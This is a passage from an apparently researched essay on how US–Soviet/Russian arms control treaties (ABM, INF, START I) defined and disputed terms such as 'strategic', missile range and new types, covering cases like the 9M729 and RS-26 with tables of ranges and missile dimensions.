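Statement D still served a purpose under this reading, because it confirmed that neither side could deploy a fixed, land-based laser, even inside a permitted defence area, until both had agreed on limits for it. Its opening words also support the traditional view. They describe the statement as a way to help enforce the existing obligation not to deploy missile defences except as Article III allowed, which makes little sense if that obligation did not cover new technologies.

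The verb "create" in Statement D was less helpful. According to a memorandum published by the State Department, both governments thought it could include research, development and testing. One group of government lawyers argued that the treaty as a whole allowed a country to create new components only if they were fixed and land-based. Another replied that this did not follow from the language or the negotiating record.

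The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, was in one respect more cautious than Sofaer. In *Weighing the Evidence*, it called the text "at best ambiguous" about the missile-defence programme, though it thought the provisions as a whole favoured the broad reading. It also pointed to a practical drawback of the traditional reading, which would have prevented the United States from testing an airborne optical sensor at the full performance that a missile defence required.

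### What the negotiators and the Senate understood

The negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on future systems and that the Soviet delegation had resisted them. Sofaer cited this resistance as evidence that Moscow had never accepted a ban on testing. But the Soviet delegation did accept Statement D, and the question was how much it had conceded by doing so. Sofaer's reasoning also counts against the American reading of "heavy" missile, because the Soviets had refused to define the term.

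The American negotiators disagreed among themselves. Gerard Smith, the delegation's leader, and John Rhinelander, its legal adviser, defended the traditional reading. Paul Nitze, another former delegate, by then advising the Reagan administration, supported the broad one. Their memories carry less weight than the documents because each man was also involved in the dispute over the new programme.

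In March 1987 Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, published his own review of what officials had told the Senate in 1972, how the two governments had behaved since then, and the negotiating record. He concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on the traditional reading, and that the ambiguities in the negotiating record were not enough to overturn that reading.

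Nunn's evidence from the Senate hearings mattered more in the American debate than in negotiations with the Soviet Union. As Graybeal had said of the SS-19, a presentation to Congress could not change what the two countries had agreed. But Nunn also argued on constitutional grounds that if a president could win the Senate's consent with one interpretation and his successor could adopt another, the Senate would not know what it was approving.

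The Soviet Union also defended the traditional reading by then, although its delegation had resisted American proposals for controls during the negotiations. In the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later arms talks, an American negotiator described the Soviet position as being that the treaty permitted only the components defined in Article II, within its limits, and prohibited all others. This was even stricter than the reading of many American critics, who thought the treaty allowed tests of fixed, land-based lasers at agreed ranges.

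The traditional reading fits the treaty's wording and purpose better. The restrictions were meant to prevent rapid deployment, and a country that could test a complete missile defence in space would have much of what it needed to deploy one quickly. Still, the negotiator's admission of failure is good evidence that the drafters left a gap, and Sofaer did not invent the gap.

The broad reading had little practical effect. Eight days after McFarlane's television appearance, Secretary of State George Shultz said the administration considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep the programme within the traditional limits. Congress later withheld money for tests that went beyond those limits. The dispute led senators in 1988 to seek written confirmation that the INF Treaty covered future weapons. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading of the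 ABM Treaty.

### Numbers for shorter-range defences

The end of the Cold War reopened the question of where permitted defences, such as air defence, ended and missile defence began. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud short-range ballistic missiles at Israel and at the allied troops in Saudi Arabia. The United States wanted better defences against such missiles, and the ABM Treaty did not limit those defences. But the treaty banned giving them the ability to counter "strategic" missiles, and it did not define that word either.

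According to the Congressional Research Service, an old Soviet submarine missile made it harder to define a "strategic" missile. The Interim Agreement covered the SS-N-5, which could fly only 1,400 kilometres, about a quarter of the minimum range for an ICBM. If every missile with a longer range than the SS-N-5 counted as strategic, a defence against China's 3,500-kilometre CSS-2 would fall under the ABM Treaty.

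American officials had long used a rough threshold in their own reviews. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators in 1972 that a test was outside the ABM category if the target flew no faster than 2 kilometres per second and the interception took place no higher than 40 kilometres. These limits were known as the "Foster Box". A test that exceeded them required a closer review but was not automatically a violation.

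Speed is a useful measure because a missile has to fly faster to go farther. Suppose a missile reaches its full speed near the ground, and ignore air resistance and the Earth's rotation. The lowest speed v that will carry it a given distance is then given by v² = 2gRs ÷ (1 + s), where g is gravitational acceleration, R is the Earth's radius, and s is the sine of half the angle between the launch and impact points, measured at the Earth's centre.

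| Range | Lowest speed needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 420 km | 2.0 km/s | speed limit in the Foster Box |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s | SS-N-5 |
| 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s | CSS-2 |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | shortest-range ICBM |

These figures are approximate, and a real missile needs slightly less speed if it finishes its burn high up and already some way toward its target. The United States first proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM only if it had been shown to be able to destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. That would have allowed defences against the CSS-2. Russia wanted to limit the defences themselves because it feared the United States might use them against Russian strategic missiles.

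On September 26, 1997, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a compromise. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), the parties would treat a land-, sea- or air-based defence as compliant with Article VI(a) if it met three conditions during testing:

- the interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second;
- the target missile flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second;
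- the target missile's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

The limit on the target's speed was more important than the limit on its range. A missile fired steeply upward can come down very fast close to its launch site, so a range limit alone would have allowed tests against targets that fell like ICBM warheads.

For slower interceptors, these conditions determined whether a country had given a defence forbidden capabilities or tested it in an ABM mode, so neither side had to establish what the other intended. The parties also agreed that a missile tested "even once" against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in all its launches, which prevented an obvious evasion. But the conditions applied to tests, so a defence might still be able to hit a faster missile than any it had been tested against.

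### The interceptors that stayed in dispute

The Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) set the same limits on targets for systems with interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second, but it did not establish that a system tested within those limits would comply with the treaty. Each country still had to judge its own systems against the treaty's original, undefined wording. For example, the United States could test a 4-kilometre-per-second interceptor only against permitted targets and declare it legal, while Russia could answer that the interceptor still had the "capabilities" that Article VI(a) prohibited.

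The second statement also brought back some general language. The parties could deploy these defences if they would not pose "a realistic threat" to another party's strategic nuclear force, and the scale of deployment had to be consistent with the missile programmes the deploying country faced. The statement set no number for either condition.

The drafters were more exact about space. They banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based interceptors against shorter-range missiles, and of space-based components using "other physical principles" that could substitute for those interceptors. This prevented a repeat of the 1985 dispute for this class of defences, because a lawyer could no longer argue that the ban covered deployment but not testing.

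Some members of Congress worried that the United States would hold back its faster interceptors to avoid arguments with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. Others thought the 1997 agreements allowed too much missile defence. President Bill Clinton said he would submit the agreements to the Senate after the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty on long-range weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but Clinton left office without submitting the agreements. They never entered into force, and the ABM Treaty ended in 2002.

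## How did the INF Treaty's range and testing rules enter the 9M729 dispute?

In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a longer range than the INF Treaty allowed. It later identified the missile as the 9M729, also known as the SSC-8. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty set its central limits in kilometres and included a rule for determining a missile's range, so the two governments argued mainly about facts. But the treaty also let each country test naval and air-launched missiles from land, and American officials eventually accused Russia of using this exception as cover for the 9M729. The treaty's wording mattered more in disputes over another Russian missile, the RS-26, and over Russia's complaints about American launchers, target missiles and drones.

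### Two rules for range

Article II of the *INF Treaty* defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air by "aerodynamic lift" for most of its path, as an aircraft does. A ballistic missile instead coasts for most of its flight. The treaty banned a ground-launched missile of either kind if it was a "weapon-delivery vehicle" with a range capability of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

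Article VII, paragraph 4, set different range rules for new ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range was "the maximum range to which it has been tested". A cruise missile's range was "the maximum distance which can be covered" if the missile flew "in its standard design mode" until it ran out of fuel. This distance was measured along the flight path over the ground, so a missile that flew in loops and landed near its launcher could still have a long range.

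Under the treaty, a ballistic missile's range depended on past flights, which the other side could observe, while a cruise missile's range depended on a flight it might never have made. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains that a cruise missile can turn or come down early, and its range varies with altitude. Analysts could therefore rarely determine a missile's range from one test, and would also need to estimate its fuel and weight.

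Suppose a cruise missile burns the same amount of fuel on every kilometre and lands after 480 kilometres with a fifth of its fuel left. Its range under the treaty is 600 kilometres (480 ÷ 0.8), so the treaty bans it if it is ground-launched. Its range would be under 500 kilometres only if it landed with less than 4 percent of its fuel left (480 ÷ 0.96 = 500).

The treaty's range and testing rules did not apply to the missiles that Article III listed by name. According to NTI, the Soviets held that the SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometres in a test and was listed only because the United States had insisted. Its inclusion caused controversy in the Soviet Union, but the treaty required the Soviets to destroy the missile whatever its range.

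### The notes of May 1988

The INF Treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed did not define "weapon-delivery vehicle". After the argument over new technologies under the ABM Treaty, senators wanted to prevent anyone from later exempting a missile because it carried a new kind of weapon.

On May 12, 1988, the United States sent the Soviet Union a note that defined a weapon-delivery vehicle as a ground-launched missile in the banned range that a party had tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon". The note defined a weapon as "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy its target, whether it used "current or future technologies". In a reply dated the same day, the Soviet Union repeated the American text in full and accepted it. At the end of May, the two governments exchanged further notes that gave this agreement the same force as the treaty.

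In 1972 the United States announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile, which the Soviet Union declined to accept. With the INF Treaty, the Americans got a signed answer on the meaning of "future technologies" before ratification, and that meaning did not become a dispute under the treaty.

### The exception for tests from land

The treaty did not limit missiles that ships or aircraft carried, even if they had the same range as the banned ones. Developers may want to test such missiles from land because it is cheaper and makes it easier to collect data. Article VII, paragraph 11, therefore excluded a cruise missile from the ban under these conditions:

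- it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode";
- it took off from a test site;
- its launcher was fixed, on land and "used solely for test purposes";
- the launcher was "distinguishable from GLCM launchers", meaning launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles.

The other side could use satellites to check where the launcher stood, whether it was fixed and what it looked like. But the first condition depended on what the owner planned to do with the missile, which made it a purpose-based exception like the one the Soviet Union had claimed for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

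### The American account

Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the accusation in most detail at a press briefing in November 2018. According to Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, Russia proceeded as follows:

1. Probably by the mid-2000s, it began secretly developing the 9M729 at the Novator design bureau, which was working on similar missiles that the treaty allowed.
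2. In the late 2000s it began flight tests, and it first flew the missile from a fixed launcher to distances "well over 500 kilometers".
3. It then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher, but to less than 500 kilometres.
4. By 2015 it had completed the test programme. The two sets of tests together gave it a missile that could fly a forbidden distance from a truck.

The long flights were legal if Russia meant the missile for ships or aircraft, and the short flights from a mobile land launcher were legal if the missile could not reach 500 kilometres. A missile that had already flown much farther than that was illegal on a mobile land launcher, so the accusation depended on whether Russia had used the same missile in both sets of tests.

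Russia's original intentions affect when the violation began, but either way it would have broken the treaty by 2015. If Russia had always meant to base the 9M729 on land, the treaty's exception for testing naval missiles from land never applied, and even the long-range test flights were violations. If Russia had started with a naval missile and later adapted it for trucks, those flights were legal at the time, and the violation began when it tested the missile from a mobile launcher.

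The exception slowed the American response. The tests began in 2008, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Obama administration briefed Congress in late 2011, raised the issue with Russia in May 2013, and made a public accusation in July 2014. Some senators suspected that the administration had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty while the Senate was considering it. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a House committee in 2015 that the United States had seen the early tests but had no reason to assume that the missile was for use on land, which it learned only later in the test series.

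Her explanation is plausible because the early tests, as Coats described them, would have looked just like legal tests of a naval missile. But it does not explain the whole delay, since the administration waited well over a year after briefing Congress before approaching Moscow.

### Russia's denial

According to Coats, Russia did not admit the missile existed until the United States published its designation, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then said the missile's range was legal. In November 2018, Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, described the missile as an upgraded one for the Iskander-M, a mobile system with a shorter range. He said Russia had launched it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site in September 2017 and that it had flown "less than 480 km".

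At a meeting in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the banned range. In return, they wanted the Americans to show that US launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection could not "confirm the distance that missile can travel", and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and their launchers.

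Eight days later, Russia showed journalists and foreign military attachés a launcher and the missile's container at a display near Moscow, but not the missile itself. Officials said that the 9M729 had the same engine and fuel system as the older 9M728, and was 53 centimetres longer because of a bigger warhead and new guidance equipment. They gave its range as 480 kilometres, compared with 490 for the 9M728. General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded Russia's missile troops and artillery, added that, apart from ICBMs, every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit.

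A heavier missile with the same fuel and engine would have a slightly shorter range, so the Russian figures were consistent with each other, but they did not show how far the older missile could fly. Russia had tested the 9M728, also called the R-500, to only 360 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some outside analysts thought it could fly several times farther. As with the SS-25 and the SS-13, Moscow was comparing a disputed missile with an older one whose characteristics only Moscow knew.

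### Could the fixed-launcher tests have been something else?

Matveyevsky's statement contradicted the American account, unless he was leaving out tests of naval missiles, which the Russian table of tests at the display did not list. If so, Russia could have flown a naval missile such as the Kalibr well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher at Kapustin Yar, and he could still have been right about missiles for use on land. This explanation would also require the United States to have misidentified the missile as the 9M729.

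Some evidence supported the idea of a naval test. In October 2014 a Russian news article quoted a defence ministry source about a 2013 test in which a "naval cruise missile" launched from a "ground-based platform" had flown 2,600 kilometres. Pavel Podvig, the specialist on Russian nuclear forces whose work on radars appears above, considered a related possibility in 2015. He pointed out that if Russia had ever launched the Kalibr from a mobile launcher on land, the missile would have counted as ground-launched and the test would have violated the treaty.

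The Congressional Research Service thought a mistake of this kind was an imperfect explanation. The United States had collected its evidence over several tests, and Gottemoeller had said the violation was not a technical one. Russian officials had not publicly offered this defence either, although it was the obvious one if true. Coats said Russia still refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests.

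Russia is unlikely to have made the long flights somewhere other than Kapustin Yar, because Coats said that it had tested the permitted missiles from the same site as the 9M729. The United States could have narrowed the disagreement by saying publicly which of Matveyevsky's claims was false and giving the date of one long flight.

### What the public could check

The United States said it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. It did not publish the tracking data, so outsiders could not check whether the same missile had flown from both launchers. The NATO allies endorsed the finding in December 2018, which suggests the evidence they saw was strong.

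| Claim | Who made it | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The 9M729 exists and has a mobile launcher | both governments | Russia's display in 2019 |
| It flew well over 500 km from a fixed launcher | United States | no published test data |
| The same missile then flew from a mobile launcher | United States | no published test data |
| Its maximum range is 480 km | Russia | a diagram and a container, but no independent measurement |
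| One flew more than 1,200 km in October 2025 | a Ukrainian military source | marked debris more than 600 km from Russian territory |

The debris in the last row is the best public evidence so far. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cited a senior Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. Reuters also reviewed photographs of wreckage from the western village of Lapaiivka, where two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, examined the images with other analysts and found the parts consistent with what he expected of the 9M729.

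If Russia launched the missile from its own territory, it flew at least 600 kilometres, 25 percent farther than the claimed maximum of 480. The wreckage does not prove what Russia tested before 2015, because it does not show where the flight began and Russia could have given the missile more fuel after the treaty ended. But it makes the claimed maximum much harder to believe, and together with the American finding it suggests that Russia probably violated the treaty.

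An earlier inspection might have settled the matter. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It*, Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, proposed that Russia show American technical experts the missile so they could see the size of its fuel tanks. With the volume of the tanks and some knowledge of the engine, experts could probably tell a missile that flies 480 kilometres from one that flies 2,500, although Thompson was right that looking at a missile does not measure its range. The 2,500-kilometre figure is an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

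Making sure that Russia showed inspectors a normal missile would have been harder. In 1988 the two sides had solved this problem for the missiles they were about to destroy. The owner presented usually at least eight to twelve of each item, and the inspectors chose one at random to weigh and measure. The two sides had no similar procedure for a new missile that one of them said was legal, and the right to on-site inspections had expired in 2001.

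Very little in this dispute depended on an ambiguous term. Article II did not define a "type" of missile, so Russia could have argued that the truck-launched 9M729 and the naval Kalibr were separate types. But the treaty banned the 9M729 if it could fly more than 500 kilometres, whatever its relation to the Kalibr.

### The RS-26

The case of the RS-26, a ballistic missile with a mobile launcher, was the reverse. The facts were mostly public, and the question was what the treaty made of them. The Congressional Research Service lists four flight tests:

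| Date | Distance | Result | Reported payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 5,800 km planned | failed | one warhead |
| May 2012 | 5,800 km | succeeded | one warhead |
| October 2012 | 2,050 km | succeeded | one warhead |
| June 2013 | 2,050 km | succeeded | a "new combat payload", perhaps several warheads |

Under Article VII, a ballistic missile's range was the farthest it had flown in a test. The RS-26 had flown 5,800 kilometres, so it was an ICBM, and the INF Treaty did not cover it. That classification depended on one successful flight, which exceeded the treaty's upper range limit by about 5 percent. The missile would have been illegal if Russia had made only the two later flights, because both were within the banned range.

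American officials had known about this possibility since 1988, when senators asked whether the Soviet Union could build a missile like the banned SS-20, test it beyond 5,500 kilometres, and then test it at shorter ranges. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, answered that a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres would exempt a missile from the treaty, even if many later tests were shorter.

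The State Department then qualified his answer in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It wrote that the treaty could still cover the missile if the long flight used a different configuration of boosters or warheads than the later flights did. A missile that flew far with one light warhead, and then a shorter distance with several, might count as a new intermediate-range missile.

On that interpretation, the June 2013 test could have been a violation if the new payload was different enough. The October 2012 test probably was not, since the missile reportedly carried one warhead, as it had in May. But the letter did not show whether the Soviet Union agreed with the interpretation, and the treaty had no rule about configurations. As with the SS-19, the United States had explained a limit to its own senators without getting the Soviet Union to agree to it.

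Russia may have had an innocent reason for the RS-26's short flights. They ended at Sary-Shagan, where Russia tests missile-defence radars, and Russia had fired older SS-25s along the same route to study how to get past missile defences. Some American critics thought Russia wanted the RS-26 for targets in Europe and Asia. The treaty's text allowed the missile either way, and the United States never found it in violation. In its 2018 compliance report, the United States stated that the illegal cruise missile was a separate weapon.

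This gap mattered less militarily than it might seem. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense in 1988, acknowledged that the Soviet Union could aim its existing long-range missiles at Europe without violating the treaty.

### The launchers in Romania and Poland

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. The most serious charge concerned the Mk 41, a launcher that American warships use for both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. To launch interceptors against ballistic missiles, the United States installed a land-based version in Romania, which became operational in 2016, and planned another in Poland. The interceptors were legal because Article VII exempted missiles developed and tested only to hit objects above the ground. Russia objected that the launchers could also fire Tomahawks.

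The treaty defined a GLCM launcher as a fixed or mobile land-based mechanism "for launching a GLCM". The Congressional Research Service notes that the definitions were somewhat circular. A missile counted as ground-launched if it came from a ground launcher, and a launcher counted as a ground launcher if it fired ground-launched missiles. Russia could argue that a Tomahawk would become ground-launched once its launcher was on land.

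The United States replied that the Tomahawk in service was a naval missile and that it had never tested the launcher with a ground-launched missile. It also said that the land-based launcher lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment for firing Tomahawks.

Article VII supports the American position. It classified launchers by what they had "contained or launched", or by what a country had tested them to launch, not by what they could be adapted to launch. On this reading, the Romanian launchers were legal as long as the United States had not fired a cruise missile from that type of launcher on land. But Russia also had an argument, because the words "for launching" in Article II could refer to what a launcher is able to do.

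The missing equipment was also hard to see from outside. The treaty required a test launcher for naval missiles to be visibly different from a GLCM launcher, but it had no such rule for a missile-defence launcher. Agreed inspections of the sites would have helped, and Pifer suggested letting Russian experts open some of the launchers to see that they held interceptors. The experts would have learned what was in those launchers that day, but not what the United States could load later.

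After the treaty ended, the United States built a land-based launcher of the kind Russia had described. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that the US Army's Typhon system combines a variant of the Mk 41 with supporting ground equipment and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that adapting the design was practical, but not that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks.

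### Target missiles and drones

Russia's complaint about target missiles had less basis in the treaty's text. The United States tested its missile defences against rockets that imitated incoming missiles. One, the Hera, used stages from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometres. Russia said such targets had "similar characteristics" to banned missiles.

Article VII, paragraph 12, of the INF Treaty allowed booster systems that would otherwise have looked like banned missiles. A country could use only existing types of booster stage, and none from the missiles listed in Article III. It could fly the boosters only for research and development, to test something other than the booster itself. It could have no more than 35 launchers for them, all fixed, above ground and at sites named in the treaty's data memorandum, and it had to announce each launch at least ten days ahead.

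The allowance depended partly on purpose, but most of its conditions were things the other side could count or see. The 1988 notes also confirmed that the treaty covered only vehicles for delivering weapons, and the targets had never carried a warhead. If the United States met the other conditions, the Hera was legal.

The charge about armed drones was stronger than it sounds. A drone is unmanned, propels itself and flies on wings, so it fits every part of the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Some American drones could fly more than 500 kilometres and carry weapons. The definition did not require the vehicle to destroy itself or fly only one way, and the 1988 notes expressly covered a missile that a country used "to carry" a weapon.

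American officials answered that drones were "two-way, reusable systems" and that the treaty did not restrict them. The Congressional Research Service adds that drones take off and land like aircraft, without a separate launcher. It also suggests that drones are not really unmanned because pilots control them from the ground. This is unconvincing, since "unmanned" ordinarily means nobody is on board.

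The context favours the American reading. The treaty was about missiles, it regulated them together with their launchers, and the 1988 notes defined a weapon-delivery vehicle as a kind of missile. Few people would call an aircraft that returns to its runway a missile. But this argument uses the ordinary meaning of "missile" to limit a definition that was meant to replace it. If the negotiators had added "one-way" to the definition, Russia would have had no case. Of all the charges on either side, this one came closest to a real ambiguity in a definition, although it never became as important as the 9M729 charge.

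### From the treaty to a moratorium

The Special Verification Commission took up both sides' complaints in November 2016 and again in December 2017, without progress. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019. Donald Trump had also objected that it did not bind China.

Vladimir Putin then announced that Russia would not deploy missiles of the formerly banned ranges in "any given region" until American ones were deployed there. NATO governments rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Russia did not count the 9M729 as having a banned range, so the factual dispute over its range carried over into the new commitment.

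The moratorium was also less precise than the treaty, since it did not define a region or specify whether a missile brought in temporarily counted as deployed. The US Army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in 2024 and used it in exercises in Australia in July 2025. Russia ended its moratorium on August 4, 2025. Its foreign ministry referred to "de facto deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. A government that took "deployed" to mean permanently based could have said that neither exercise met the condition.

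The Russian statement applied a rule from the defunct treaty to an American launcher. The United States had tested a new ballistic missile, the PrSM, beyond its original design maximum of 499 kilometres. The missile was designed for a mobile launcher called HIMARS. Under Article VII, once a launcher had fired a banned missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers of that missile, so Russia argued that all HIMARS launchers would have become illegal.

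By then Russia had used another intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine. Putin said in August 2025 that serial production had begun, and Belarus planned to host the missile from 2026.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia says will stick to nuclear weapons limits if US does* (2026). Those limits do not cover missiles such as the 9M729. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, pledged in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

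## How did START and New START define the same things?

George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in Moscow on July 31, 1991, less than four years after the INF Treaty. It limited each country to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 6,000 warheads and 3,600 metric tons of total throw-weight. To apply the throw-weight limit, both governments needed an agreed throw-weight for every missile, which SALT II had not given them. START I supplied those figures, along with a long list of definitions and the right to inspect. It settled what "heavy" meant and what a country could encrypt, but it did not end every argument over what counted as a new missile.

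### Definitions with numbers

START I defined 124 terms in one annex, which the U.S. State Department published as *Terms and Their Definitions*. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) hosts the U.S. government's commentary on the annex, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*. Several entries in the annex replaced wording that had previously caused problems.

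| Question | Earlier wording | START I |
|---|---|---|
| When is a missile heavy? | undefined in 1972; in 1979, heavier than the SS-19, with no figure | launch-weight above 106,000 kg or throw-weight above 4,350 kg |
| When is it a new type? | more than 5 percent different in any listed size or weight | a separate margin for each measurement |
| May a country encrypt telemetry? | yes, unless this impeded verification | no, except on a limited number of flights |
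| Is a new bomber the size of the Backfire a heavy bomber? | not covered by size; a Soviet assurance dealt with the Backfire itself | yes, unless its owner shows otherwise |
| How early does a ban on a weapon apply? | when a country "develops" it | when a country "produces" it, even a single prototype |

The drafters took both numbers that define a heavy missile from Soviet data on the SS-19. The American figures of 1979 were 90,000 and 3,600 kilograms. If those figures reflected what analysts believed about the SS-19, they were about 15 and 17 percent too low, although the Soviet Union may also have made the missile heavier after 1979.

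Any new bomber with an area of more than 310 square metres, seen from above, counted as heavy unless its owner convinced the other side that it lacked a heavy bomber's range and nuclear cruise missiles. The drafters preferred "produce" to "develop" because production is easier to check, and because the two governments had disagreed about what "develop" meant in the ABM Treaty.

A missile was a new type under START I if it differed from every type already declared in at least one of these respects:

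- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant in any stage;
- launch-weight, by 10 percent or more;
- the length of the missile without its front section (the part that holds the warheads), or the length of its first stage, by 10 percent or more;
- the diameter of the first stage, by 5 percent or more;
- throw-weight, by an increase of 21 percent or more, if the length of the first stage also changed by 5 percent or more.

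Most of these margins were wider than SALT II's 5 percent because governments now had a different incentive to misclassify missiles. SALT II's limit of one new type gave a government reason to pass off a new missile as an existing type. START I allowed new types of light missile and let a country give a new type more warheads than an existing one, so a government might want to claim that a missile it already had was a new type. According to the American commentary, the drafters meant to require "significant effort, including engineering development and flight-testing" before a missile could qualify as a new type.

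### How to calculate throw-weight

The treaty's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, also published by the State Department, set out how to find the figure for a new ICBM:

1. The owner calculated the greatest weight the missile could send 11,000 kilometres. It could use its own method, but had to assume a spherical Earth that does not rotate, no air resistance on the warhead, and full fuel tanks. It could set aside no more than 1 percent of the propellant in a solid-fuel stage as unusable, or 2 percent in a liquid-fuel one.
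2. It then had to demonstrate at least that weight in flight tests. The first seven tests did not count unless one of them carried much more than the later ones.
3. The greatest weight demonstrated became the official figure, rounded to the nearest 50 kilograms.

Without the first step, a country could have tested a missile with a light load, declared a low throw-weight, and added warheads later.

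For an existing missile, the official figure was the most it had carried in a test, and that figure could not grow by more than 21 percent. If the two governments disagreed about the figure for a new missile, they used the owner's figure until their joint commission settled the dispute. This favoured the owner, but both sides could keep adding up the totals in the meantime.

The annex also defined what to weigh, which SALT II had left open to argument. It defined a missile's "payload" as everything that separated from a stage at or after a specified moment near the end of powered flight, except the protective shroud and the fuel burned.

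### Telemetry and the baseline

START I replaced SALT II's conditional rule on encrypting telemetry with a ban. It also banned jamming and "encapsulation", which meant recording data aboard the missile instead of broadcasting it. Each country could exempt a limited number of flights a year, but on those flights it could encrypt only data about the missile's front section. The two sides also exchanged tapes of their telemetry.

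The treaty's database covered missiles, launchers, bombers and their bases as of September 1, 1990. Each side had to update its own data every six months and report most changes within five days. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, another part of the American commentary, explains that including a figure did not mean the other side had accepted it. Otherwise a government could have answered any later challenge by saying that the figure was agreed. The main exceptions were the initial throw-weights and warhead numbers of existing missiles, which both sides accepted.

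Each country could check many of the other's figures in person. Before the treaty entered into force, the two sides exhibited their missiles and bombers for each other to measure. For each new missile type, the State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* required the owner to show the first stage separately and the assembled missile outside its launch canister. Inspectors could visit up to 15 times a year to check facilities against the latest data.

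### The SS-25 under the START I test

The United States estimated that the SS-25 had 50 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, enough by itself to make it a new type under SALT II. Under START I, the same increase would not have made a missile a new type if its first stage was identical.

Russia's declared dimensions for the SS-25, which Podvig reproduced in *Is RS-24 a new missile* (2007), show how different an older missile would have had to be.

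| Measurement | SS-25 | The SS-25 is new if the older missile measured |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | 45.1 tonnes | at most 41.0 or at least 50.1 tonnes |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | at most 16.8 or at least 20.6 m |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | at most 1.71 or at least 1.89 m |
| First-stage length, on its own | 7.4 m | at most 6.7 or at least 8.2 m |
| First-stage length, with the 50 percent gain in throw-weight | 7.4 m | at most 7.05 or at least 7.79 m |

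If the American estimate of throw-weight was right, a difference of about 40 centimetres in the length of the first stage would therefore have settled the matter. For a solid-fuel missile, this meant the length of the rocket motor, which inspectors could measure with a tape. If the diameter, launch-weight or overall length differed by enough, they would not have needed to know the throw-weight.

The result would also have had the opposite legal effect, so Moscow would have gained nothing by calling the SS-25 a modernized SS-13. START I allowed the SS-25 if it passed the test as a new light missile. Otherwise it was a version of the SS-13 whose throw-weight had grown by 50 percent, which exceeded the 21 percent limit on growth.

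Neither government had to run this test, because Article III of the 1991 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* listed the SS-13 and SS-25 separately among the existing types. The list named the missiles each country had. It did not settle the old dispute over SALT II, and the Soviet Union did not admit to a violation by agreeing to it.

### Was the RS-24 a new missile?

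In May 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which carries several warheads. It was apparently a version of the Topol-M, a single-warhead missile that Russia had declared a variant of the SS-25 (called Topol in Russian). START I prohibited increasing the number of warheads attributed to a type. Russia therefore could not put more warheads on the Topol-M, but a new type could carry several.

Podvig compared the declared figures for the Topol and Topol-M. The throw-weights below follow from his statement that 1,210 kilograms would be 21 percent more than the Topol's throw-weight and less than 1 percent more than the Topol-M's.

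| Measurement | Topol | Topol-M | Difference | Needed for a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | 45.1 tonnes | 47.2 tonnes | 4.7 percent | 10 percent |
| Length without front section | 18.5 m | 17.9 m | 3.2 percent | 10 percent |
| First-stage diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | 3.3 percent | 5 percent |
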